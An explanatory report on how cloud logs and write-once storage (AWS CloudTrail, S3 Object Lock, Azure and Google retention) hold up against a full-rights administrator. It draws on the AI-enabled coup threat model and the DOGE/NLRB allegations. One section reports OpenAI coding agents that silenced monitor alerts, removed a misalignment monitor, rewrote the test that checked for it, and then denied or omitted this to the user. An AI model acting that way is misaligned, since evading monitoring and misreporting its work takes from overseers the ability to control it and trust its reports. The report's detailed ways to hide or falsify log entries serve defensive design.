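# Write-once and tamper-evident logs: records that an administrator cannot silently alter

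## Logs, administrators and the ways a record can be falsified

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a computer system writes as they happen. Most logs are kept for routine purposes, such as working out why a server crashed. Some are later used as evidence, when an investigator, a court or a board wants to know who did what and when. A log can only serve as evidence if the people whose actions it records cannot change it undetected.

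Write-once storage prevents a stored item from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. A tamper-evident log includes extra data that lets a reader detect changes. Either one is usually enough against an employee with few permissions. Administrators are harder to guard against because they control the storage, the keys and often the logging software. The useful test of a design is therefore how well it protects records from a dishonest administrator.

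### What an entry holds and where it travels

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines an event as an observable occurrence in a computing asset, and a log entry as the information about one such event. Scarfone and Souppaya wrote the guide for NIST, the US standards agency, to replace the 2006 edition. It was still a draft as of March 2026, and NIST was working through public comments on it, according to the agency's *Log Management* page.

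CloudTrail, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), records what users and programs do in a customer's account. A sample entry in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* records that a user named Mary_Major switched on recording for a log named myTrail on 19 July 2023, at 21:33:41 UTC. The entry also lists her account number, the network address and tool she used, the data-center region, and an identifier for the request. It shows that she had opened her session about 22 minutes earlier without a second login factor.

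Such an entry identifies a credential, so anyone who had Mary_Major's access key would produce the same entry. AWS takes the entry's time from the host that serves the request, so a user cannot change it by resetting a laptop's clock, but a reader has to trust the host.

Logging involves an event, a collector, a store and a reader. The collector is software that notices the event, writes an entry and sends it to the store, where the reader, a person or a program, later looks at it. Scarfone and Souppaya also include disposal, the scheduled deletion of old entries. Someone can falsify the record at each handover by switching off the collector, editing the store or giving the reader a doctored copy. In many companies, one small group of administrators controls the whole path.

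### Cloud accounts and the full-rights administrator

A cloud account holds a customer's resources, such as storage, machines and databases. The terms here are Amazon's, but other large clouds have similar structures under other names. Administrators give each user or program in the account a set of permissions. The root user, the owner login created with the account, is outside this scheme. AWS warns that anyone with the root user's credentials has unrestricted access to everything in the account.

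Large customers join their many accounts into an organization. One account, the management account, creates the others, sets policy for them and pays the bills; AWS describes it as the organization's "ultimate owner". The rest are member accounts. The management account can impose service control policies, which limit what anybody in a member account may do. According to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot access denied issues for a root user*, ordinary permission policies cannot restrict a root user, but a service control policy can restrict one in a member account.

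However, AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that these caps do not affect users or roles in the management account. AWS therefore advises customers to keep their resources in other accounts and to use the management account only for tasks that need it. This is sensible protection against accidents and theft, but it does not restrict whoever controls the management account.

AWS also lets that person use the management account to delete a member account's root login, permit its recovery, or close the member account. They can also remove a storage policy that denies access to everyone, even though such a policy looks much like a lock.

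The worst case is a full-rights administrator, a person or program with every permission in an organization's cloud, including control of the management account and the identity system (the software that controls who can log in, and as whom). This administrator can create logins or use somebody else's, so even an authentic log entry may identify the wrong person. By definition, though, the administrator has no power over the cloud provider's staff and machinery, other organizations' accounts, or copies already sent outside the organization.

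Few real employees have this much access. Assuming an administrator with full rights is also a harsher test than one common in research. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), whose assumptions resemble those of earlier work, considers an attacker who breaks into a machine and gains full control of it shortly after the machine has recorded the break-in. The design has to protect only the entries made before the attacker gained full control, so a log counts as unaltered even if the attacker falsifies every later entry. The paper also assumes that the attacker could not read the secret keys before then, and that the machine periodically sends its logs to a separate, trusted one. An administrator with full rights has control from the start, so no entries predate that control, and may well run the trusted machine too.

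### Why the question arises at AI developers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives a much-discussed reason to plan for such a powerful insider. It argues that seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could do much of that work instead. If a handful of people at one developer had sole access to such systems, they would need fewer willing helpers.

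AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and add filters and monitoring. A guardrail-free model is a version without those protections. Forethought considers insiders the most significant threat with these models, above all senior executives, because they may already have permissions that give them access to such a model, or may be able to demand those permissions. It therefore concludes that security must hold against even the most senior insiders. Its suggestions include offering guardrail-free models only through interfaces that log and monitor their use, requiring several people to approve access, and not training such models at all. Not training them offers less protection than it seems to, because technical staff fine-tune models all the time, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) can produce a model that acts against its original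 rules.

The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the report acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such systems will arrive. A trustworthy log is worth having even without them, because it could help catch an insider who uses an unrestricted model to plan a fraud or a network intrusion.

Forethought raises a sharper objection to its own argument, which is that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It gives three replies. Some safeguards, such as government oversight and terms of service with technical enforcement, cannot be removed by one person. Others become hard to remove once they are established, well justified and easy to live with. And some leaders may only contemplate a coup if they see a clear opening, so closing that opening early may keep them from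 considering one. The first reply seems the strongest for logs, but a chief executive could still order a log switched off unless some part of it is beyond the company's power to undo alone.

If nobody outside a company can observe how it uses a model, the company's own log may be the only record of that use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) report a significant information gap about how companies handle internal deployment, by which they mean making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. They write that companies could plausibly run internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but there is no public evidence either way. They also warn that a few people could accumulate power inside a company undetected.

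Suppose that at one in the morning, an administrator with full rights at an AI developer starts a model without guardrails on the company's cloud machines. The administrator asks it questions for three hours (running a trained model to produce output is called inference), copies the answers and shuts everything down. The logs would ordinarily show a login, a read of the files that hold the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), machines starting and stopping, and perhaps the questions and answers. To hide all this, the administrator needs a log that would convince a board member or an outside auditor that nothing unusual happened that night, because people would ask about an empty one.

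### Seven failures

There are seven distinct ways for the log of that night to end up false, incomplete or useless.

| Failure | Definition | Example from the night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alteration | An entry stays in the log but its content changes. | The entry for the 1 a.m. start now names an approved test model. |
| Deletion | An entry disappears while later entries remain. | The read of the weights is gone; the entries on either side are still there. |
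| Truncation | The latest entries disappear, so that the log looks merely shorter. | At 4 a.m. the log ends at 12:58, as if nothing had happened since. |
| Insertion | Somebody adds an entry for an event that never took place, or gives an entry a false earlier date. | An approval for the run, dated the previous afternoon, first appears at breakfast. |
| Omission | An event takes place and no entry ever reaches the log. | The collector did not cover that model, so the questions left no entry. |
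| Split view | Different readers receive different versions of one log. | The security team's version shows the run; the auditor's does not. |
| Loss of readability | The stored data survives but the key that decrypts it does not. | The night's entries sit in storage, intact and encrypted, and nobody can open them. |

An administrator can combine these. Rewriting a log from some point onward, for instance, is truncation followed by insertion.

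Truncation, the removal of a log's most recent entries, needs its own row because checks that catch other deletions can miss it. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, describes a log in which each entry is mathematically linked to the one before. A change in the middle breaks every later link. But if the last three hours of entries are removed, the remaining links are still valid and the log passes the check. To detect the loss, a reader needs the latest link and the number of entries from an independent source.

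Omission is even harder to guard against, because there is no stored data to protect. Designers often assume that it doesn't happen. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on blocking intruders by analyzing audit logs, assumes that its logs are complete, but acknowledges that attackers may exploit blind spots in collection and that its system can analyze only the events it observes. A person reading the logs also can't take into account events that were never recorded.

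The other rows describe problems for particular defenses. A lock on stored items protects a false entry as well as a true one, which if anything makes insertion more attractive. In a split view, each version can pass every internal check, so readers discover the fraud only when two of them compare copies. After a loss of readability, the storage system can still correctly report that nobody has touched the data.

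### Preventing a change, revealing a change

Zhao and colleagues distinguish tamper-proof logging, which aims to make modification infeasible, from tamper-evident logging, which lets an auditor detect modification afterwards. The tamper-proof systems they review rely on special hardware, and some write each entry to non-rewritable storage as the event occurs. This is slow because the machine must finish storing each entry before it can proceed. Tamper-evident systems attach short cryptographic tags to entries, to be checked later.

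Detection may come too late, depending on the misuse. An auditor who finds an altered entry next quarter can still do something about embezzlement. But if the misuse was preparation for a coup of the kind Forethought describes, there may be nobody left to act on the finding. Prevention also has a weakness, because a store can only block changes to entries that have reached it.

A change to a log is silent if no reader outside the administrator's control has any check that would expose it. Whether a change is silent therefore depends on what those readers have kept. Suppose the log had 10,000 entries at midnight and has 9,600 in the morning. A reader who wrote down the midnight count knows that at least 400 entries are missing, whatever the administrator does to the rest, while a reader who sees only the morning's log has no reason to suspect a change.

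A visible gap in a log shows that something is missing, though not what, and gives an investigator a time and a place to start. How strongly it suggests tampering depends on how often the system loses entries on its own. Under heavy load, logging systems can lose entries even when nobody interferes. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of the data, while the team's own system lost almost none. An administrator can plausibly blame a gap at 2 a.m. on the software if the system routinely drops a third of its entries, but not if it almost never drops any.

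### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Most tamper-evident designs rest on three tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The widely used SHA-256 turns an input of practically any length, whether one log entry or a whole archive, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Forethought recommends hashing a model's weights right after training, saving the hash in multiple safe places and checking regularly that it has not changed. Keeping copies in separate places matters because anyone can compute a hash, so an administrator who alters an entry can also replace the old hash with a new one. The check works only if the reader got the original hash from somewhere the administrator could not reach.

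A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, it is a function F that takes a key K and a message M and produces a tag T:

T = F(K, M)

The tag has a fixed length of τ bits. The writer stores it with the entry, and a checker who has the same key recomputes it and compares. The usual security goal is that somebody without the key cannot tell tags from random bits. A forger would then have to guess, with a 1 in 2^τ chance of success per try, which is hopeless for a 128-bit tag. Because the writer and checker share the key, either could have produced a given tag, so it cannot settle a dispute between them.

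A digital signature removes that drawback by using a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key, which anybody may have, can only check them. An outside auditor can therefore verify a signed log without being able to forge one. However, a signature shows only that somebody used the private key on exactly this data. It does not prove the date or that the data is true.

Encryption hides a log's content from anyone without the decryption key, but does not by itself show who wrote the log. It also makes the seventh failure possible. Signing a log does not encrypt it.

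Detecting a falsified record therefore depends on who can use the keys. *BioFirewall* describes a system whose current release puts the log and the program that checks it under one administrator. The paper states that the chain reveals accidental corruption and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by somebody with full control. Adding a secret key extends detection to an attacker who can write to the store but cannot get the key. The administrator in the night case can use any key that the company's cloud holds, and so could sign the backdated approval.

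## How events reach the log, and how they fail to

Locks, hashes and signatures cannot protect an entry that never reaches the log. In the night case, a lot therefore depends on the minutes after the administrator gives the command to start the machine, before a record of that command is stored where the administrator cannot change it. Amazon documents what happens in that time in some detail.

### One command through CloudTrail

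At 1:00 a.m. the administrator asks AWS to start a machine. AWS says CloudTrail records calls from any client, including a web page, a command-line tool or a script.

AWS classes this as a management event, roughly an operation on the account's resources or settings, such as creating a machine or changing a permission. Management events go into Event history, which is on by default. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes it as an immutable record of the past 90 days in each data-center region.

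Reading a stored file is a data event, an operation on or inside a resource. CloudTrail leaves data events off by default and charges extra for them, and the customer has to specify which resources to cover. They do not appear in Event history at all. So if the company keeps its model weights in Amazon's storage service, S3, the read of the weights leaves no CloudTrail entry unless somebody switched on recording for that storage beforehand. This is arguably the most telling event of the night, and the default settings miss it. (The questions put to the model are a separate problem, because the software that runs the model has to record them.)

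Customers who want to keep management events for more than 90 days, or to record data events, can create a trail, which copies entries to an S3 bucket (a storage container) they choose. CloudTrail delivers the entries in compressed files about every five minutes. AWS does not guarantee this timing, but Tracebit, a security company, compared the entries' timestamps with their delivery times and found the five-minute figure accurate.

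CloudTrail aims to deliver each entry at least once, so it occasionally delivers one twice. Both copies have the same identifier. An auditor counting entries has to discard the duplicates first, and shouldn't mistake them for insertions.

If the customer has enabled log file integrity validation, CloudTrail also hashes every log file it delivers. Each hour it writes and signs a digest file that lists the past hour's log files and their hashes, as AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains. The log file for the 1:00 command would typically arrive at about 1:05, and the digest that covers it within roughly another hour.

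The administrator cannot alter the copy in Event history once it exists, because Amazon holds it and gives customers no way to edit it. The copy in the bucket becomes unalterable at about 1:05 at the earliest, and only if the bucket itself blocks changes. The digest makes later edits detectable but does not prevent them. Since Amazon computes the hash on its own side, even an edit made before Amazon issues the digest should produce a mismatch.

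Between 1:00 and 1:05, the entry destined for the bucket exists only inside Amazon's systems. The administrator cannot edit it there but can control where it goes. If the bucket is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the entry for 30 days. Incorrect bucket permissions also block delivery.

So far the provider has written the entry, which is the favorable case. When the company's own software writes the log, the entry starts out on a machine that the administrator controls, and the administrator can tamper with it until it leaves that machine. Software that sends a batch every five minutes exposes up to five minutes of entries at a time. Sending each entry immediately shortens the exposure but slows the machine down.

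### Records the customer can turn off, and records the provider keeps anyway

A customer can stop or delete a trail at any time, but event history continues, whatever the trail's settings. Google Cloud also lets customers control some logs but not others. Its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that customers cannot configure, exclude or disable Admin Activity logs, which record changes to how resources are configured, such as new machines and new permissions. Google writes these logs even if the customer turns off the logging service's programming interface. Customers do control Data Access logs, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* says they can also exclude Policy Denied logs.

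Google's retention figures below come from Inventive HQ, a technology guide, except for the 30-day default, which comes from Crucial Exams' *GCP Professional Cloud Architect Practice Question*.

| Record | Can the customer turn it off? | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS Event history | No | 90 days |
| AWS trail | Yes | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a limit |
| Google Admin Activity log | No | 400 days, fixed |
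| Google Data Access log | Mostly yes | 30 days by default; adjustable from 1 to 3,650 days |

If the night run took place on 1 January, Amazon's record of it would expire after 90 days, at the start of April, and an auditor who comes once a year would probably miss it. Google would keep its record for 400 days, about a month longer than the time between annual audits.

Daniel Berulis, who helped run Microsoft's Azure cloud at a US federal agency, describes its logging in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). He says that security staff can search raw threat-hunting data up to 30 days back, and that anyone with owner-level rights over an organization's whole Azure environment can restrict who sees logs, send them elsewhere and, in some applications, remove them entirely.

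Filtering a log is harder to notice than turning it off, because the log keeps growing and looks healthy. The filter's definition is the only sign of what the log leaves out. A CloudTrail trail can record only the management events that change something, or only those that read. CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store for the same events, can filter by the name of the action or the identity of the requester. Customers have ordinary reasons to filter, since high-volume logs are expensive.

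AWS also lets a customer set up one trail for a whole organization. Member accounts can see the trail but cannot change or delete it, which protects it from an administrator whose rights are limited to one member account. An administrator with full rights can still change or delete it, because they control the management account, which owns the trail.

That leaves the entries in Event history and Google's Admin Activity log as the most likely to remain after the night. They would show the machine starting and stopping but not the read of the weights. The company also controls who can read them. AWS lets customers withdraw a user's permission to view Event history, so an administrator who cannot alter or delete the record may still be able to prevent a colleague who suspects something from seeing it before it expires after 90 days.

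### Making silence visible

A log may have few entries because little happened, or because the log is broken or someone has altered it. To let a reader tell the difference, the writer has to add entries whose absence the reader would notice.

Take a log that the AI developer's own software writes. The software numbers every entry, and every half hour it adds a heartbeat, an entry that means only that logging is running. In the morning an auditor finds these four entries in a row:

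| Number | Time | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,117 | 00:30 | Heartbeat |
| 4,118 | 00:41 | Nightly backup starts |
| 4,119 | 00:58 | Nightly backup ends |
| 4,131 | 04:30 | Heartbeat |

The entry numbers jump from 4,119 to 4,131, so 11 entries are missing. Seven of them should be heartbeats, one for each half hour from 01:00 to 04:00, which leaves four for other events. The night run would ordinarily have produced four: a login, a read of the weights, a machine starting and the machine stopping. The auditor can't confirm from the numbers that the missing entries came from the run, because four failed backup jobs would leave the same gap, but does know how many entries to look for and in which hours.

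Suppose instead that the administrator deleted nothing but switched off the logging software from 00:59 until just before 04:30. The 04:30 heartbeat would then be number 4,120, leaving no gap in the numbering. Only the seven missing heartbeats would reveal the outage.

A filter defeats both checks. If the software ran all night with a setting that made it ignore this one machine, the auditor would still find eight heartbeats, all on time and numbered 4,120 to 4,127 with no gap, because the ignored events never received numbers.

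Both checks also assume that the administrator cannot write convincing entries. An administrator who can forge them could delete the 11 entries, insert seven false heartbeats and renumber the last one as 4,127. To catch that, the auditor needs either a number recorded earlier where the administrator couldn't reach it, or entries protected by keys the administrator doesn't have.

CloudTrail's digests can serve as heartbeats. Its ordinary log files can't, because CloudTrail delivers none when an account makes no calls. It delivers a digest every hour, even when there is no activity, as AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains, so a missing digest may indicate an interruption. Each digest also refers to the one before it. If a customer stops logging and later restarts it with validation on, CloudTrail begins a new series, and the first digest leaves the fields for the previous digest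 empty. An auditor who finds such a digest in the middle of January knows that somebody interrupted logging or validation, and can work out for how long to within about an hour, though routine maintenance would leave the same trace.

Like the numbered log, the digests can't show that an event was never recorded. The only log files that AWS's validation tool checks are those the digests reference, so a trail that never covered reads of the weights still passes.

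An alert on changes to logging settings can reveal that someone has stopped a trail before anybody notices a gap in the log. According to an AWS study guide by Varughese, EventBridge, an Amazon service that passes events to other programs, receives such events within seconds, well before they appear in the log file. An administrator may be able to silence the next alarm but can't recall a message that has already reached somebody outside the company. AWS also sells CloudTrail Insights, which looks for abnormal call volumes and error rates but is unlikely to flag one login and one machine start.

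The remaining way to detect a filtered event is to compare the log with a second record, kept for a different purpose and ideally controlled by different people. A cloud bill is a good candidate, because it will include the charge for three hours on a machine that runs a large model whether or not anybody logged the start. Firewalls also count the bytes that leave a network. These records are coarse, and neither would show what the administrator asked the model, but an administrator with full rights would have to falsify them as well to keep them consistent with the log.

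### Microsoft's lost logs

Providers lose logs, too. Late in the evening of 2 September 2024 (UTC), a software bug caused some of Microsoft's internal log collection programs to begin malfunctioning when they uploaded data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, a fix for a different bug in the log collection service triggered the problem. The customer notification that Business Insider obtained gave the dates as 2 to 19 September, but CISO2CISO, a site that republishes security news, reported that the problem lasted as late as 3 October for some services.

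The gaps affected Entra, which manages logins, and the security products Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft confirms partial loss of security log data on multiple platforms* (2024). Microsoft called the data "partially incomplete" and said no security compromise was involved. It fixed the problem by reversing a change to the service.

Customer-facing services kept running, so no outage alerted customers to the loss, and they depended on Microsoft to tell them. Microsoft said it had notified everyone affected, but Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said he knew of two customers who had lost data and had not been notified, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

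Nobody has suggested that an administrator caused this, and a customer's administrator could not have done so even with full rights. But the gap weakens the assumption that the provider's logs are complete. An intruder active in an affected system in mid-September 2024 may have left fewer traces by luck, and an insider whose entries are missing from those weeks can blame the gap. A customer sending its own heartbeats through the same pipeline would have had a chance to notice the gap without waiting for a letter.

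### Allegations at the National Labor Relations Board

Berulis's disclosure describes a case closer to that of the full-rights administrator. He worked at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles US labor disputes. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, allegedly arrived there in March 2025. His declaration is sworn, but parts of it are secondhand. He states that an assistant chief information officer phoned him on 3 March and relayed instructions to give DOGE staff accounts with owner-level rights and to keep no logs or records of creating them. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, summarizes the complaint slightly differently, as a demand for accounts exempt from network logging.

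Berulis says that on about 5 March he found that a large section of records about newly created network resources was missing and that an Azure network-monitoring tool was off. He and his colleagues could not retrieve the logs for that period, but he did have records made for other purposes. A firewall showed a large spike in outgoing data, about 10 gigabytes by his estimate, with no matching rise in incoming data. The agency's cloud bill grew by 8% in a month although the report listed no new resources, which he associates with someone creating an expensive resource, using it and quickly removing it. Later in March he saw further spikes in storage charges linked to resources that no longer existed.

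Comparison with a second record, here the firewall and the bill, gave Berulis grounds for suspicion but didn't show which files had left, who had taken them or where they had gone. He writes that it is impossible to prove definitively what data was involved. Bills can also be incomplete. He notes that an owner-level account can create separate subscriptions, Azure's billing units, whose resources don't appear in the other subscriptions' bills.

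Tim Bearese, the NLRB's acting press secretary, denied that the agency had given DOGE access or that DOGE had asked for it, and said that an internal investigation had found no breach, NPR reported. Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson, told NPR that DOGE's team had been "extremely public and transparent", including at the NLRB. But NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reports that internal documents corroborate Berulis's story and that 11 outside technical experts reviewed it. NPR reported in May 2025 that the agency's inspector general had opened an investigation.

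Some of the gaps in the logs may have an innocent explanation. Berulis himself describes immature tooling. The agency had no central system for collecting security events, and on 17 March its network team said it couldn't analyze outgoing traffic because tools were missing or misconfigured. A blank week would be evidence at an organization that logs everything reliably. With tools this patchy, it is consistent with both accounts, and nobody can produce the logs that could have settled the dispute.

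### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI runs what it calls a misalignment monitor, which watches its AI agents for behavior that conflicts with human intentions. On 20 October 2026, it disclosed that agents working on routine coding tasks had weakened the monitoring twice that month, as Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported.

On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack, a workplace chat service, into evaluation tasks, and told it not to send any messages. The agent had processed 82 Slack messages when the monitor required a check but couldn't save the reason to a database, and the job stopped, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). The researcher told the agent to save the data elsewhere and try again.

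The agent first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover safety alerts. A subagent, to which it had delegated the work, agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how the subagent emptied the alert recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, so the log stayed intact, but no alert reached a human. The main agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

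On 6 October an agent that used GPT-6 Astra was copying part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had warned it never to disable the monitor. When the first agent passed the job to a subagent, it softened that requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both it and the subagent took this as permission to leave the monitor out. The finished code had no monitor, and the test that checked for monitoring had been replaced with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked directly, the agent denied removing the monitor, a claim OpenAI calls false.

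The replaced test is the most instructive detail for anyone designing a log. A test that fails when monitoring disappears works much like a heartbeat, since both reveal that monitoring has stopped, but this test was in code that the agent had permission to edit. The alert lists had the same weakness. Neither agent needed anything close to full rights. Each also left the change out of its account to the user, so a reader who relied on that account had no reason to check further.

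Mynavi News reports that OpenAI caught both changes on the day they happened, though its systems did not automatically stop either job. OpenAI has also found several cases in which an agent that was itself still monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

OpenAI has updated Auto-Review, an automated reviewer that it requires for all internal use of its coding tool Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable the monitor. It also plans to set monitoring requirements for every category of work and automatically shut down anything that falls short, a system it was still building in late October. This second measure is stronger because it doesn't depend on catching the edit that removed the monitoring. It is still unclear whether the agents misunderstood the monitor's purpose or have some tendency to evade it. OpenAI says that it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation",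 and ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company is developing evaluations to find out.

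## Write-once storage in the cloud

CloudTrail delivers the log file that covers the 1:00 a.m. command to the company's S3 bucket at about 1:05. In an ordinary bucket, anyone with the right permissions can delete or replace the file. Write-once storage prevents this until a set date, and its strictest forms prevent it even for people who hold every permission. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer write-once storage, and in their documentation they often call it WORM, for "write once, read many".

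### How S3 Object Lock works

Amazon S3's write-once feature, Object Lock, works only in buckets that use versioning. When someone saves a file under an existing name in such a bucket, S3 keeps the old and new files as separate versions, each with its own identifier. Requests that give only the name return the newest version, so a reader who wants an older one has to give its identifier.

Once a customer has turned on Object Lock for a bucket, nobody can turn it off or suspend versioning there, according to AWS's *Configuring S3 Object Lock*. Each object version still needs its own lock, which consists of a retain-until date and a mode. The program that uploads the file can set both. If it doesn't, S3 applies the bucket's default, if there is one. It adds the default retention period to the version's creation time and stores the resulting date with the version.

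The mode determines whether anyone can end the lock early. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete the version, make the lock expire sooner or remove the lock. The request must include an instruction to bypass the lock, but AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* warns that Amazon's web console includes it by default. An administrator with full rights has this permission, and so could use the console to delete a file in governance mode without noticing the lock.

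In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can delete or overwrite a locked object version, shorten its retention period or change its mode. The only documented way to delete the version early is to close the AWS account that holds it. Anyone with permission to set retention can still extend the retention period.

A legal hold is a separate lock with no end date. Companies use it when they don't know how long they will need a file, for example during an audit. It stays until somebody with the legal-hold permission removes it. If the version also has a retention period, S3 keeps the version until both have ended.

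S3 has two kinds of delete request. A permanent delete specifies a version, and if that version is locked, S3 returns error 403, access denied. A simple delete gives only the file's name. S3 returns 200 OK, the code for success, but removes nothing. Instead, it adds a delete marker, a placeholder that becomes the newest version, so the file looks deleted to anyone who requests it by name alone. This confuses enough customers that AWS has a help article on why they can still delete files from a bucket with Object Lock.

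### The log file on day 10

Suppose the night run is on 1 January 2027, and the company's log bucket has a default retention period of 365 days in compliance mode. The log file arrives at 1:05 a.m., so S3 sets its retain-until date to 1 January 2028. On 11 January, day 10, the administrator hears that an auditor is coming and tries to get rid of the file.

| Attempt on 11 January 2027 | S3's response | Effect on the original |
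| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently delete the version | 403, access denied | None |
| Delete the file by name | 200 OK | A delete marker hides it |
| Upload a doctored file under the same name | Success | It becomes an older version, behind the doctored one |
| Bring the date forward or switch to governance mode | Refusal | None |
| Remove a legal hold, if the file has one | Success | None; the retention period still protects it |
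| Add a lifecycle rule (an automatic schedule) to expire old files | Success | A delete marker hides it once the rule runs |
| Remove the bucket's default retention | Success | None, but later files can arrive without a lock |
| Turn off Object Lock or suspend versioning | Refusal | None |

The original survives all eight attempts. If the company had chosen governance mode, the first and fourth would have worked, and the auditor would have found no trace of the file in the bucket.

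Unless the administrator gives the doctored file its own retention setting, the bucket's default locks it for 365 days too. The forgery then stays in the bucket until 11 January 2028, ten days longer than the original it was meant to replace.

A ninth attempt, deleting the encryption key, can make the file unreadable without changing it.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's Azure has time-based retention policies, which a customer can apply to a whole container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket) or to individual versions of files. A new policy blocks deletion and overwriting of the data it covers, but it starts unlocked, so users can shorten or delete the policy itself. Microsoft therefore recommends locking it soon, typically within 24 hours. Once a policy is locked, users can only extend it, and they can extend a container policy at most five times.

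Locking a policy by mistake can have lasting consequences. In *WORM blob storage on Azure*, a question on Microsoft's help forum, a customer described testing the feature with three small files and a locked policy of 146,000 days, the 400-year maximum. The customer asked whether the test account could be deleted sooner. A Microsoft employee replied that Azure does not allow customers to delete the container or the storage account while a locked policy protects files in it.

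Google Cloud can lock retention for a whole bucket or for an individual file. A bucket's retention policy covers existing and new files, and locking the policy is irreversible, according to Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock*. The retention setting on an individual file is either unlocked or locked. Google Cloud calls these states governance and compliance in one of its programming interfaces, using the names of Amazon's modes.

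| Setting | Who can shorten, lift or bypass it early |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon, governance mode | Users with the bypass permission |
| Amazon, compliance mode | Nobody |
| Azure, unlocked policy | Users who can edit the policy |
| Azure, locked policy | Nobody |
| Google, unlocked bucket policy | Users who can update the bucket |
| Google, locked bucket policy | Nobody |
| Google, unlocked file setting | Users with the override permission |
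| Google, locked file setting | Nobody |
| Legal hold (Amazon or Azure) | Users with permission to remove it |

"Nobody" here means no user acting on the stored file. It does not address the provider's own staff or what happens when a customer closes the account that holds the file.

The four settings that nobody can lift early give nearly the same protection to a file that is already locked, but differ more in how they treat files added later. A locked policy on a Google bucket or an Azure container applies to every later file, and nobody can weaken it. Google's locked file setting covers only the file that has it, and Amazon's compliance mode covers only a single version of a file. An administrator can still change the Amazon bucket's default for future versions.

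### Hidden originals

A lock covers a single version, so it cannot guarantee that a reader sees that version. An auditor who opens the 1 January log by name gets the false file after the doctored upload, or an error after a simple delete. In either case, the auditor might conclude that they have seen everything the bucket contains.

Listing all versions of the file solves most of this problem. A log file from 1 January with a second version from 11 January is suspicious whatever the second version contains. If the company has enabled CloudTrail's signed digests, they provide a further check, because the doctored file won't match the hash that Amazon recorded for the original.

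Delete markers are harder to detect afterwards. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* states that write-once protection never extends to them, even when the underlying file is locked. An administrator could therefore remove a marker after the auditor has left, and the list of versions would no longer show that the file had been hidden. CloudTrail records the marker's creation and removal only if the company has switched on data events for the bucket, so an auditor who relies on the bucket should check that it has.

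On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, users cannot replace a file under a retention policy unless versioning is on. With versioning, a newer version can take the original's place, as on Amazon, but the original stays in storage. Google Cloud also does not lock a file's editable metadata, so a user may be able to relabel a log file even though nobody can change its contents.

### Files that arrive without the full lock

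On Amazon S3, a retention setting that arrives with a file overrides the bucket's default, so a company may believe that its bucket locks every log for a year when some files have a much shorter lock. In AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events*, Gummett and Wong state that a bucket default "is not an enforcement control". If the company's own software uploads its logs, an administrator who controls that software could have it request a one-day lock for each file. S3 would enforce that lock and then allow deletion on the second day. Google avoids this by keeping a file until both the file's retention period and the bucket's have ended.

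Amazon's remedy is a policy that rejects any upload whose retention setting falls outside the permitted range. A customer can attach it to the bucket or use a resource control policy, which applies across an organization's accounts. Amazon recommends the resource control policy because neither a bucket policy nor the administrator of a single account can override it. But a full-rights administrator also controls the management account and can change the organization's rules. Those changes affect only later uploads, so the log of 1 January would stay locked.

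The administrator can also remove the bucket's default retention, so that new files are no longer locked by default. CloudTrail's Event history records this change, but the trail delivers its copy of the entry to the bucket a few minutes later, so the log file that contains it may arrive unlocked. If the administrator deletes that file, the remaining evidence is the entry in Event history, which is kept for 90 days, and a digest that still lists the deleted file.

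An alert that reaches somebody outside the administrator's control is a better answer because it doesn't depend on the bucket. S3 Inventory, an Amazon reporting feature, can also help. It regularly lists each file's retain-until date, mode and legal hold, so a reader can notice that files stored after 11 January have none. AWS warns that these reports can take up to 48 hours to produce.

Google's and Azure's locked policies prevent this change, but an administrator can still send future logs to a different bucket. Another gap in Amazon S3 is that it cannot deliver server access logs, which record the requests a bucket receives, directly to a bucket with Object Lock. A company that wants to lock these logs has to copy them into such a bucket, and the logs stay unlocked until then.

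### Expiry and holds

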